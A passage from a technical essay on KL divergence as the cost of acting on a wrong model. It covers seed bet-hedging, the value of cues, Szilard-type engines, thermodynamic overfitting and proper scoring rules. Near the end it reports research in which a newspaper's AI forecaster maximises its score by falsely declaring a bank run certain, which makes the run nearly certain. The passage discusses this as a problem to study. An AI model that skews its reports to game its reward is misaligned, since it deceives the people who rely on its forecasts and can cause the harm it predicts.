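and its growth rate follows the three-term formula with this Q. Two thirds germinating gives a Q of one half, which equals P, so the divergence is zero and growth is 1.208 bits a year, the same as for the evenly split specialists.

However, Q can no longer take every value. The population acts as if wet years had a probability of 1/4 when every seed stays dormant and 5/8 when every seed germinates. Hedging is best when the true probability lies between these limits. Outside them, the best population has a single type and some divergence remains. If nine years in ten are wet, for example, every seed should germinate and the divergence is still 0.283 bits. Better information about the climate wouldn't remove this divergence, because it comes from limits on what the seeds can do, so a positive mismatch term is not always a sign of error.

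Rivoire and Leibler prove a bound that holds for any payoffs. Let Q now stand for the climate that best suits a population's mix, rather than for the mix itself. If the true climate is P, the population's growth rate is at most D(P||Q) below the best it could achieve. The loss can be much smaller. In a population suited to a climate with 75% wet years, all the seeds germinate. That is also the best response to 90% wet years, so the population loses nothing in that climate, even though the divergence is 0.105 bits. Ben's estimate of 0.75 for the bent coin was harmless for the same reason.

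### What a cue is worth

An early rain shower might indicate a wet year. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of information as how much a population's maximum growth rate increases when the population can respond to such a cue. This increase is also the most that the ability to respond could reduce a lineage's growth rate before the lineage would grow faster without it.

Suppose the seasons are equally likely and the whole population receives the same cue. The table compares the cue's mutual information with its value to the specialists and to the less specialised seeds.

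| How often the cue is right | Mutual information, bits | Value to specialists, bits | Value to ordinary seeds, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.337 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.453 |

For specialists, the value of a cue always equals the mutual information between the cue and the environment. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain this with an example of ten equally likely environments, with only one type surviving in each. Without a cue, a tenth of the population survives. A cue that narrows the possibilities to five environments carries 1 bit of information and doubles the number of survivors.

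For the ordinary seeds, the two quantities are equal only if the population can match the true probabilities both without the cue and after every possible signal. The 60% cue meets this condition because it moves the probability of a wet year to 0.6 or 0.4, both of which the seeds can match. A 90% cue moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, which are too extreme for the population to match. The resulting average divergence is 0.194 bits, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.531 and 0.337.

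In general, the value is

$$\Delta G = I(X;S) - \big[D_{\text{with cue}} - D_{\text{without cue}}\big],$$

where the two divergences are the smallest average ones the available types allow. The bracket is never negative. To see why, take the best population that responds to the cue and average its proportions over all the signals. A population that used these average proportions every year would have no greater divergence from P, because averaging can cancel errors but never add to them. The best population without a cue does at least as well as that one. The mutual information is therefore an upper limit on the value of a shared cue, whatever the payoffs.

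An upper limit is useful when biologists can't measure fitness directly. Mafessoni and colleagues consider a marine midge that times its adult emergence to the tides, the moon and the time of day. They assume that it can reproduce only in a narrow window, and estimate that this timing gives it an advantage of at most about 5 bits per life cycle, or a factor of 32.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues report that the best field studies find roughly as much variation in life histories as the theory predicts. But it is often hard to tell whether organisms vary at random or in response to cues, and some may do both.

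### Private signals and inherited ones

This limit assumes that all the organisms receive the same cue. Rivoire and Leibler show that the value can be higher if each organism has its own sensor. For the specialists, with equally likely seasons and sensors that are right 90% of the time, a single shared sensor is worth 0.531 bits. If each organism has its own sensor and the errors are independent, each can follow its own sensor, and 90% of the population will suit the season every year. The remaining uncertainty lowers the growth rate by −log 0.9, or 0.152 bits, so the sensors are worth 0.848 bits. This is more than the 0.531 bits any individual receives, but no more than the information in the source that all the sensors read, which here is 1 bit.

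When each organism fully trusts its own sensor, the sensors' differing mistakes mean that the population hedges without any organism having to calculate anything. If all the organisms fully trusted one shared sensor, the population would go extinct the first time that sensor was wrong.

Organisms can also inherit information. If seasons tend to repeat and only the matching type survives, every parent is of the type that suited the previous season, and its offspring can use that type as a record of the season. For the specialists, Rivoire and Leibler find that this record is worth the mutual information between one season and the next, which is 0.531 bits if each season has a 90% chance of repeating the last. A cue is then worth only the information it adds to the parent's type, so one that repeats last year's weather is worth nothing. A population also can't gain from signals that reveal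 a season only after it has passed, although the mutual information between the full histories of seasons and signals includes what those signals reveal.

### Environments that last for many generations

Bacteria may live in one environment for many generations before it changes. Kussell and Leibler (2005), in *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments*, studied populations in this situation, where what matters is how often cells switch from one type to another. Rivoire and Leibler rederive the result for environments that last long enough for the best-suited type to take over. If the cells can't sense the environment, their best strategy is to switch at random with the same probabilities as the environment does. The penalty for any other switching rates is a relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence:

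$$\text{loss per generation} = \sum_x P(x)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here P(· | x) gives the probabilities of the next environment after x, including no change, and Q(· | x) gives the probabilities that a cell suited to x keeps its type or switches to another. The penalty covers errors about which environment comes next and when. Even with the right switching rates, the population grows more slowly because it is uncertain about both and because a new type needs time to take over.

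If two environments each last 100 generations on average, then under this formula cells that switch at five times the best rate lose 0.036 bits a generation, while cells that switch at a fifth of the best rate lose 0.012. Switching too often is worse in this case because it moves extra cells out of the best type in every generation, whereas switching too rarely does harm only when the environment changes.

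*Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) confirms that switching rates that match the environment's are best when the environment changes slowly, but finds that the best rates no longer match at intermediate speeds. At those speeds, a population's switching rates do not directly reflect its environment.

### Agents that learn

A lineage with fixed proportions can't correct them, so its Q improves only if better lineages replace it. An agent that takes part in many rounds can change its own Q. Kemp and Bettencourt (2023), in *Learning increases growth and reduces inequality in shared noisy environments*, model investors who each see a private signal, divide their resources among the possible events and collect a return on the share that was right. The odds are fair, which means that M equals the overall frequencies of the events. An agent's resources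 then grow at the rate

$$G = I(X;S) - \sum_s P(s)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term is the information in the agent's signals, and the second is the average divergence of its beliefs from the true probabilities. In their model with two equally likely events, an agent whose signal is right 70% of the time could grow its resources at 0.119 bits a round. If it believes the signal is right 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.222 bits, which exceeds the information in the signal, so its resources shrink and it would do better to ignore the signal.

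Bayesian learning moves the belief toward the truth as evidence accumulates. When the evidence has as much weight as the initial guess, the agent's estimate is 80% and its growth rate is 0.078 bits. At three times the weight, the estimate falls to 75% and the growth rate rises to 0.109 bits.

Kemp and Bettencourt also simulated populations whose members began with different beliefs. Learning raised average growth and slowed the rise in inequality, because everyone's beliefs converged on the same probabilities. This result requires stable probabilities and equally informative signals for all agents. If some agents have more informative signals, the first term of the formula differs between agents, and learning doesn't close that gap. Pooling signals might close it, and *Information synergy maximizes the growth rate of heterogeneous groups* extends the formula to groups that pool their signals,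 with the group's shared beliefs in the divergence term.

### Fewer types than seasons

A plant may have only two types for three kinds of year. Mafessoni and colleagues examine cases in which one type is the best available for several seasons. Suppose three seasons have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the same type suits the second and third. The entropy of the seasons is 1.5 bits, but a perfect cue is worth only 1 bit to specialists, since telling the last two seasons apart changes nothing. In general, the value of a perfect cue falls by

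$$\sum_{x\in B} P(x)\log\frac{P(B)}{P(x)},$$

where B is the group of seasons that share a type and P(B) is their total probability.

In the growth formula, each such group counts as one season in both the entropy and the divergence. The payoff term must use the shared type's own payoff, which may be lower than a specialist's. A type that covers two equally likely seasons is better than a separate specialist for each if it earns more than half of what each specialist earns in its own season. The entropy in the formula therefore depends on the organism as well as the weather. Rivoire and Leibler make the same point with a horse race in which only bets on the winner pay. The order of the other horses adds to the entropy of the race but doesn't affect how fast the gambler's money grows.

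When there are few types, the best strategy can also change in complicated ways. In one example from Mafessoni and colleagues, germinating is better than staying dormant in the two extreme kinds of year but not in the intermediate one. As floods become more likely, the best strategy changes from all seeds germinating to a mix, then to all dormant, then back to a mix and finally to all germinating.

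### A habitat that fills up

All the growth rates so far assume that a population can multiply forever. Gulec, Iliiasova and colleagues (2026), in *Bet-hedging via Kelly betting in a limited environment leads to logistic growth*, consider a habitat with a carrying capacity K, the largest population it can support. Each attempt to reproduce is an even-money bet that succeeds with probability p. Kelly's rule stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of the population, so the expected population multiplies by 1 + (2p − 1)². Under logistic growth, the standard S-shaped curve for crowded populations, a population of size S multiplies by 1 + r(1 − S/K), where r is its growth rate when uncrowded. The two are equal if

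$$2p-1=\sqrt{r\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)}.$$

As the habitat fills, p falls toward one half, the bets shrink to zero, and growth stops. The algebra alone is weak evidence that Kelly betting causes logistic growth, because Gulec and colleagues chose p to make the two expressions equal.

Their simulation is a better test. Organisms live on a grid of 400 tiles, and those that reproduce send offspring to other tiles. If the target tile is occupied, both parent and offspring die, and nothing can use their tiles again. The population sets its bets by the fraction of usable tiles that are empty. When offspring could land anywhere, the average over 10,000 runs closely followed a logistic curve. When they could reach only neighbouring tiles, the population almost died out. It kept making large bets because the grid as a whole had plenty of room, but the tiles within reach were crowded, so it was in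 effect acting on a wrong Q. Staking only 75% of the Kelly amount left a larger population in this case.

The analysis by Gulec and colleagues has no divergence term, and they don't claim that their rule is optimal over the long run. The three-term formula assumes that P is fixed, but in a limited habitat the chance of success depends on how much the population has already grown, and therefore on its earlier bets. Every population that survives there also has a long-run growth rate of zero, however good its model. The relevant measures of success are then its size and its risk of extinction, and the divergence no longer measures the loss from a wrong model.

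## An engine that extracts work using a model of its input

Knowing what is likely to happen can also help an engine extract work. Work is energy in a form that can lift a weight or drive a motor, whereas heat is the energy of random molecular motion. The air in a room holds plenty of heat, but if everything is at the same temperature, no engine can keep turning that heat into work unless it has a supply of information about the state of what it acts on. This section uses natural logarithms and measures information in nats, except where noted.

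### Work from a single molecule

The physicist Leo Szilard described the simplest engine of this kind in 1929. It is a box at a constant temperature T with one molecule inside. An operator slides a thin wall into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half. If the operator knows which half, the molecule can push the wall to the far end and lift a weight as it does so. Each push costs the molecule some energy, which it regains as heat from the sides of the box. The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Expansion from half the box to the whole box, V, therefore yields

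$$\int_{V/2}^{V}\frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT\ln 2.$$

This is the most work that one bit of information can provide, and it is a tiny amount. Based on figures in *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012), one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, releases about as much energy as 29 bits can provide at most at room temperature.

The expansion uses up the information, because afterwards the molecule could be anywhere. To repeat the cycle, the operator has to measure again, and erasing the old record to make room for the new one takes at least kT ln 2 of work. Because of this work, the engine does not violate the second law of thermodynamics.

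### An engine with a model

The operator doesn't need to look if the molecule is more likely to be in some places than others. Divide the box into n equal compartments, and let P(x) be the probability that the molecule is in compartment x. The engine slowly slides the walls until each compartment x fills a share Q(x) of the box, and then removes them. If the molecule is in compartment x, its space changes from 1/n of the box to Q(x), which yields kT ln[nQ(x)]. This is negative if the compartment has shrunk, since the engine then has to compress the molecule. The average work is

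$$W = kT\sum_x P(x)\ln[nQ(x)] = kT\,\big[\ln n - H(P) - D(P\|Q)\big].$$

Apart from the factor kT, this is the growth rate of a gambler's wealth at a track that pays n for 1 on every horse. The model Q is just the final position of the walls.

Four designs compare as follows for a two-compartment box with P = (0.9, 0.1). Work is in units of kT.

| Design (Q) | Work if the molecule is in the first half | Work if it is in the second half | D(P\|\|Q), nats | Average work |
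|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.226 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | −1.609 | 0.588 | 1.758 | −1.390 |

The last engine has the probabilities backwards and uses up far more work than the best one produces. Overconfidence does less harm, up to a point. Any design between 0.5 and about 0.999 still produces some work on average, but a design for 1 would have to compress the second compartment to zero volume, which would take infinite force in the one case in ten where the molecule is inside it.

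The identity depends on several idealisations. The walls move without friction, and slowly enough for the molecule to stay at the temperature of its surroundings. All the states have the same energy at the start and the end, the engine leaves the molecule completely randomised, and nothing it does affects the P of the next box. A real engine also loses work to friction and to moving the walls too quickly, and the divergence doesn't measure these losses.

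### The cost of designing for the wrong distribution

A more general result needs far fewer of these assumptions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2016), in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states*, consider any fixed process at a constant temperature, fast or slow. They ask how its dissipation, the work it irretrievably loses, depends on the distribution of starting states. Let Q be the starting distribution for which the process dissipates least, and let P′ and Q′ be the distributions into which it turns P and Q. Starting from P instead of Q adds

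$$kT\,\big[D(P\|Q) - D(P'\|Q')\big].$$

The proof treats dissipation as a function of the starting distribution. Dissipation equals kT times the rise in the system's entropy, minus the heat the system absorbs. The heat is an average over starting states, so it varies linearly with the starting distribution. Because Q minimizes dissipation, the slope at Q is zero in every direction. This condition eliminates the heat from the comparison, leaving only the two divergences. The expression is exact if Q gives every state some probability; otherwise it is only a lower bound.

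In the box, removing the walls erases all information about where the molecule started, so P′ and Q′ are the same and the engine loses an extra kT D(P||Q) of work. A process that only swaps the two states preserves the difference between P and Q, so designing for the wrong distribution loses no extra work. Other processes fall in between. A process that flips the state one time in four turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.55. If the true probability is 0.9, a design for 0.6 then loses an extra 0.179 kT, compared with 0.226 kT in the box.

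An engine can dissipate extra work and still have a high output. Suppose the molecule is always in the first half. The engine designed for 0.9 then produces 0.588 kT each time, more than the 0.368 kT it produces from the input it was designed for. It still wastes 0.105 kT, because an engine designed for the new input would produce 0.693 kT.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert extend the formula to computers, where P depends on what the user does with the machine. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of uncertain stochastic processes* (2022) examines a computer with several users. If the final state doesn't depend on the input, as when the computer erases it, the best single design is the one built for the average of the users' distributions, but some loss remains. Suppose two users are equally frequent, and one has input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other has the reverse. The best Q then gives each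 input a probability of one half, and the average loss is 0.368 kT. Later work calls this loss the mismatch cost. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023) applies it to a logic gate, and *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) applies it to algorithms that repeat the same step many times. In these algorithms, Q is the same at every step while the actual distribution keeps changing, so the losses add up.

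### Choosing the engine that produces the most work

If an engine's output depends on its model, one could find a good model by building many engines and keeping the most productive. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, analyse this procedure. Each candidate engine receives a copy of the same sequence of L inputs, x₁ to x_L, and produces

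$$W = kT\,\big[\ln Q(x_1,\dots,x_L) + L\ln n\big].$$

The second term is the same for every candidate, so the engine that produces the most work is the one whose model gave the data the highest probability. Choosing a model this way is called maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit models in machine learning.

The sequence of inputs can contain patterns that only an engine with memory can use. Suppose the inputs alternate between 0 and 1, but the first is equally likely to be either. Any single input looks random, so an engine without memory extracts no work. An engine that remembers the last input can predict every later one and extract kT ln 2 of work each time.

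The equivalence holds only among engines that would waste nothing if their models were right. Without that restriction, a well-built engine with a mediocre model could outperform a badly built one with a better model. The result also doesn't show that physical systems tend to maximise work. Boyd and colleagues ask whether the universe "naturally learns", but don't answer the question.

They also left open how the winning engine would perform on new inputs. Maximum likelihood can select an engine that performs very badly on them. If P gives the two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, there is a 35% chance that ten training inputs will all be in the first state. The winning engine then has a Q of 1 for that state, which yields the maximum gain during training and an infinite loss the first time an input is in the second state.

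Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, found the same failure in a larger test. They generated 100 symbols from a source with five hidden states and searched exhaustively for the best engines with one, two and three memory states. More memory always improved performance during training. But when the three-state engine was trained on up to about 50 symbols, its average work on new data was minus infinity. The engine makes a separate prediction in each memory state, and with so little data, it had never received one of the symbols in some state and so gave that symbol zero probability there. With nearly 100 training symbols, the same engine came close to the theoretical limit. An engine with unlimited memory could maximise its work in training by storing the training sequence, without learning anything about the source.

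The proposed remedy is to subtract the work of preparing each engine's model, which is greater for more extreme probabilities. This is equivalent to adding a constant α to every count before calculating the frequencies. With α = 1, ten identical inputs give a Q of 11/12 instead of 1, and the engine then extracts 0.366 kT on average, almost the maximum. A second penalty, for starting without knowing which memory state fits the input, counts against models whose memory states make needlessly different predictions. Physics suggests the form of the first penalty, but the size of α is still a choice.

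### Memory that predicts nothing

An engine can also lose work without having any probabilities wrong. Still and colleagues studied a system, such as a protein, that responds to a randomly changing signal from its surroundings. Because the system's state depends on the signal, it carries some information about it. Let I_mem be the mutual information between the state and the current value of the signal, and I_pred the mutual information between the same state and the next value. When the signal changes, the average dissipation is

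$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT\,\big[I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}\big].$$

The energy available for work is the system's energy minus kT times the uncertainty about its state, given the signal. When the signal changes, the state hasn't yet had time to respond, and it usually fits the new value less well than the old one. The uncertainty therefore rises, and the resulting loss of available energy can't be recovered.

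As an idealised case, suppose a signal takes two values equally often and has a 90% chance of repeating, and the system's state records the current value perfectly. The memory is 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 are informative about the next value, so the system wastes 0.325 kT at each step. If successive values were independent, it would waste all 0.693 kT. Still and colleagues call the uninformative part of the memory "nostalgia". The total dissipation is at least the sum of these losses, and the system can lose more as it settles after each change.

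They conclude that any system with memory must be predictive to reach the highest efficiency. The conclusion is limited to systems with memory because a system that ignores the signal has no nostalgia, and so no dissipation from it. The most predictive system does not always dissipate the least. In *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013), a sensor follows a signal that rises and falls regularly. For short-range forecasts, the best sensor tracks the signal immediately and dissipates nothing. Beyond a critical forecast range, a slower sensor that dissipates as much as possible predicts better, because its lag helps to distinguish a rising signal from a falling one.

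### When actions change later observations

So far, the input has not depended on what the engine does. But real surroundings can retain traces of earlier interactions. *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (2026) reports an experiment that extracted work from such traces, using a microscopic particle held by light in a viscoelastic fluid. In *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) ask which engine is best when its actions affect its later inputs.

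In their model, an agent and an environment pass a symbol back and forth. In each round, the agent sends an action A, and the environment returns an observation S. The agent converts that observation into its next action and may update its memory, R. Both sides can have finite memory. The agent operates under idealised conditions like those of the box: constant temperature, states of equal energy, and controls that return to their original positions.

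The second law limits the work in each step to the rise in the joint entropy of the agent's memory and the symbol. Averaged over many rounds, the limit is

$$W = kT\ln 2\,\big[H(A\mid R) - H(S\mid R)\big],$$

with entropies in bits. The agent gains by receiving symbols it can predict and sending back symbols that are random even to itself. If it keeps a record of an action, that action is no longer random given its memory, and the first term falls. The work capacity of an environment is the highest long-run average that any agent can reach there. It is never negative, because an agent can always return each symbol unchanged.

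If actions have no effect on observations, the two terms don't interfere. The best agent predicts its observations as well as its memory allows, and it chooses its actions uniformly at random and forgets them. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, a revised version of the paper, proves that an agent with any fixed amount of memory is optimal if and only if it follows both rules.

With feedback, the rules can conflict, as a simple environment shows. If the agent sends 0, it always gets 0 back. If it sends 1, it gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table compares several agents, with entropies in bits and work in units of kT ln 2.

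| Agent | H(A\|R) | H(S\|R) | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends 0 half the time and remembers | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sends 0 half the time and forgets | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Sends 0 about 71% of the time and remembers | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |
| Sends 0 about 71% of the time and forgets | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |

The last agent reaches the work capacity. If it remembered its actions, it would reduce its uncertainty about the next observation by 0.308 bits but lose 0.872 bits of randomness in its actions. In this environment, an agent that predicts as well as possible has to remember what it sent, so it can never gain work. Uniformly random actions aren't best either, because they bring back too many unpredictable symbols. Sending 0 more often makes the actions less random, but it reduces the uncertainty in the observations by a larger amount.

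Fiderer and colleagues assume that every agent has a full description of the environment and of its own rules, so the example doesn't show that a positive D(P||Q) is useful. The best agent knows exactly how often each symbol will come back, but it has no record of its latest action. The example shows that when actions affect P, the entropy term depends on the agent's behaviour, so a correct model is no longer enough to make an engine efficient.

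The theorem proves that such environments exist, but it does not prove that prediction is wasteful in every environment where actions have consequences. For example, if the environment returns every action unchanged, remembering the action reduces both entropies equally. Every agent then gains exactly zero, so a perfectly predictive agent does as well as any other.

These agents maximise work, so they also have no goal beyond collecting energy. Fiderer and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that a designer could give them another by making the environment return predictable symbols after desired behaviour. The agent could then extract more work by behaving as the designer wants.

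## A forecaster paid for accuracy, and any decision based on a forecast

Gamblers, populations and engines benefit from an accurate model by using it. A forecaster only reports probabilities, so someone has to pay for accuracy directly. The employer usually doesn't know the true probabilities or what the forecaster believes, so the payment can depend only on the forecast and the outcome. The formula that sets the payment is called a scoring rule. This section uses natural logarithms, so entropies and divergences are in nats.

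One obvious rule pays the forecaster, in dollars, the probability they gave to the actual outcome. For the bent coin, Ana would average 82 cents a toss by reporting her true estimate of 0.9 for heads, but 90 cents by claiming that heads is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that this "linear score" encourages exaggeration despite its intuitive appeal.

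The logarithmic score pays ln Q(x) instead, where Q is now the reported distribution and x is what happened. An employer can add a fixed fee so that the forecaster doesn't lose money. By the basic identity, the expected pay is −H(P) − D(P||Q), so the best report is P. A forecaster who doesn't know P maximizes the pay they expect by reporting their own beliefs, so the rule rewards honesty. It also rewards learning, because any reduction in the divergence raises the forecaster's expected pay.

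### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters have long used another rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it pays −(q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some sources count both outcomes, which doubles the score, or leave out the minus sign.) If the true probability is p,

$$\text{expected pay} = -p(1-p) - (p-q)^2.$$

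The mismatch term is now a squared distance. Ben, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, averages −0.18, half of which comes from his error.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both strictly proper, but they penalize errors differently. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.01%. Under the Brier score, the resulting loss in expected score is about the same as from reporting 51% for a fair coin, but under the logarithmic score it is about 180 times as large.

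With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome (Dawid, 2007, *The geometry of proper scoring rules*). Ignoring the other probabilities is a drawback for quantities such as temperature, because a forecast of 20 degrees earns no credit for being close if the temperature reaches 21. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the temperature might exceed.

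### Any decision as a scoring rule

Now suppose that nobody pays for the forecast and the agent simply uses its model to choose an action. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that almost any decision problem still amounts to a proper scoring rule. As before, a_Q is the action that looks best under Q. Give Q a score of r(a_Q, x) when x happens. An agent with the right model takes a_P, the best action under P, so no other model can have a higher expected score. If V(P) is the best achievable expected reward, then

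$$\sum_x P(x)\,r(a_Q,x) = V(P) - d(P,Q).$$

The last term, d(P,Q), is the agent's regret, and it acts as a divergence specific to this decision. It is never negative and is zero when Q equals P, though it may be zero for other models. V(P) takes the place of −H(P). The equation holds for any payoffs because d is defined as whatever the agent loses, so the useful information is in how d depends on Q.

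In Ana and Ben's choice between $7 and a ticket that pays $10 on heads, V is $7 when the probability of heads is below 0.7, and $10 times the probability when it is above. The graph of V is therefore flat up to 0.7 and then rises in a straight line. Each line shows the expected reward from one option. The agent uses its model to choose an option, and its expected reward is the height of that option's line at the true probability. With an estimate of 0.6, Ben takes the $7, which is $2 less than the ticket's expected value if the true probability is 0.9.

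In every decision, V is the upper edge of a set of lines like these, or of flat surfaces if there are more outcomes, so it is convex, meaning it can bend upward but not downward. Every proper rule also corresponds to a convex function, and vice versa. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy characterised proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and later authors extended the result. The loss from reporting Q is the gap at P between the convex function and its tangent at Q. For the logarithmic score, the function is −H(P) and the gap is the KL divergence.

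Other decisions have different divergences. If an agent has to guess a number and loses the square of its error, its best guess is the mean. The divergence is then the squared difference between the means of P and Q, so if the model has the right mean, its other errors don't add to the agent's expected loss.

The divergence is D(P||Q) if the reward is ln Q(x) plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. Dawid notes that adding such an amount changes neither the best action nor the divergence. For the gambler who reinvests everything, this amount is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds don't affect the loss from a wrong model.

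### KL divergence as an average over many bets

KL divergence can also arise from payoffs in ordinary money. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads is on sale at a price of c dollars. An agent whose estimate is q buys it if q is above c. The agent makes a mistake only if c lies between q and the true probability p, and the mistake costs |p − c|. If all prices between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average regret is half of (p − q)², so the Brier score treats all prices alike. If each price instead has a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], the total regret is

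$$\int_q^p \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = D(P\|Q).$$

These weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, so the KL divergence measures the regret of someone who faces many bets at very long odds, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. Gneiting and Raftery credit the statistician Mark Schervish with showing that, under mild conditions, any proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of such two-way choices.

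### A race paid in plain money

A single decision may depend on very little of the model. The three horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at a track that pays 3 for 1. If the gambler bets one dollar on one horse each time and doesn't reinvest, the best bet is the horse most likely to win.

| Model Q | D(P\|\|Q), nats | Horse backed | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | first | $1.50 |
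| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.054 | first | $1.50 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.273 | first | $1.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | first | $1.50 |
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.061 | second | $0.75 |

Every model that ranks the first horse top earns the same, even one with infinite divergence. The last model has nearly the same probabilities as the second but earns half as much, because a difference of one percentage point changes its favourite. This reward is an example of what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast only if its most likely outcome occurs. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so it gives a forecaster no reason to report anything beyond the favourite.

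### The square-root bound

KL divergence doesn't determine the regret in such a decision, but it does limit it. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R. Under Q, the action a_Q looks at least as good as a_P, so the average of r(a_P, x) − r(a_Q, x) under Q is zero or negative. Subtracting that average from the regret can't make it smaller:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret} &= \sum_x P(x)\,[r(a_P,x)-r(a_Q,x)]\\ &\le \sum_x [P(x)-Q(x)]\,[r(a_P,x)-r(a_Q,x)]\\ &\le R\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.\end{aligned}$$

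The remaining step relates the last sum to the divergence. Put the outcomes that are more probable under P than under Q into one group and the rest into another. If the first group has total probability p under P and q under Q, the sum equals 2(p − q). Merging outcomes into groups can't increase the divergence, since it only discards differences between P and Q. The ticket formula therefore gives a lower limit for D(P||Q), and because c(1 − c) is never more than one quarter,

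$$D(P\|Q) \ge \int_q^p 4(p-c)\,dc = 2(p-q)^2.$$

The sum is therefore at most the square root of 2D(P||Q), a result known as Pinsker's inequality, and

$$\text{regret} \le R\sqrt{2\,D(P\|Q)}.$$

A small divergence guarantees a small regret relative to R, but the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. For small errors, the bound can be almost exact. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and an agent wins $10 for correctly predicting the result. If the agent's model puts the chance of heads just under 50%, the agent chooses tails and earns $4.90 on average instead of $5.10, a loss of 20 cents. The model's divergence is about 0.0002 nats, which gives a bound of about 20 cents too. For larger errors, the bound is often loose. Ben loses $2, but the bound on his loss is $6.73. When the divergence is above half a nat, the bound doesn't rule out any loss up to R.

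The size of R matters as much as the divergence. A householder who would lose $1 million in a flood can buy insurance for $1,000. If the risk is 1% but the householder's model puts it at 0.01%, the insurance looks overpriced, and going without it costs an extra $9,000 on average, even though the divergence is only 0.036 nats. If there is no limit on the possible loss, a small divergence does not limit the average cost of relying on the wrong model.

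The square root comes from all-or-nothing choices like the one between heads and tails. When the best action changes gradually with the model, small errors usually reduce expected reward by less. The Brier score's mismatch term, for example, is at most half of D(P||Q). The bound covers only one decision, and errors can build up over a series of decisions.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

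All these results assume that P is the same whatever the forecaster reports. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work has taken it for granted. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change what happens.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability of q, the true probability becomes

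$$f(q) = q - \tfrac32\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

A forecast q is self-fulfilling if f(q) equals q, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues count only these forecasts as honest, because only these match what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. The table shows the Brier score for several possible reports.

| Forecast | True probability of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
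|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The AI earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement is false and makes the bank's failure nearly certain, even though the AI could have given an honest forecast of 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the AI similarly does best by reporting about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%.

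The formula for expected pay still holds, but P now depends on the report, so the forecaster influences the entropy as well as the divergence. An honest report makes the divergence zero, but the forecaster can earn more from a report that has some divergence and makes the outcome easier to predict.

The problem doesn't depend on having several self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose f(q) = 0.8 + 0.2(q − 0.8), so that the forecast has only a weak influence and 80% is the only honest answer. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives

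$$q - f(q) = 0.2\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

The forecaster earns the most by reporting 90%, but the true probability is then 82%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one report is honest and a different report pays more. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-paid report is almost never honest. They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, where the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the true probabilities. The Euclidean distance between the best-paid report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

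### Ways to restore honesty

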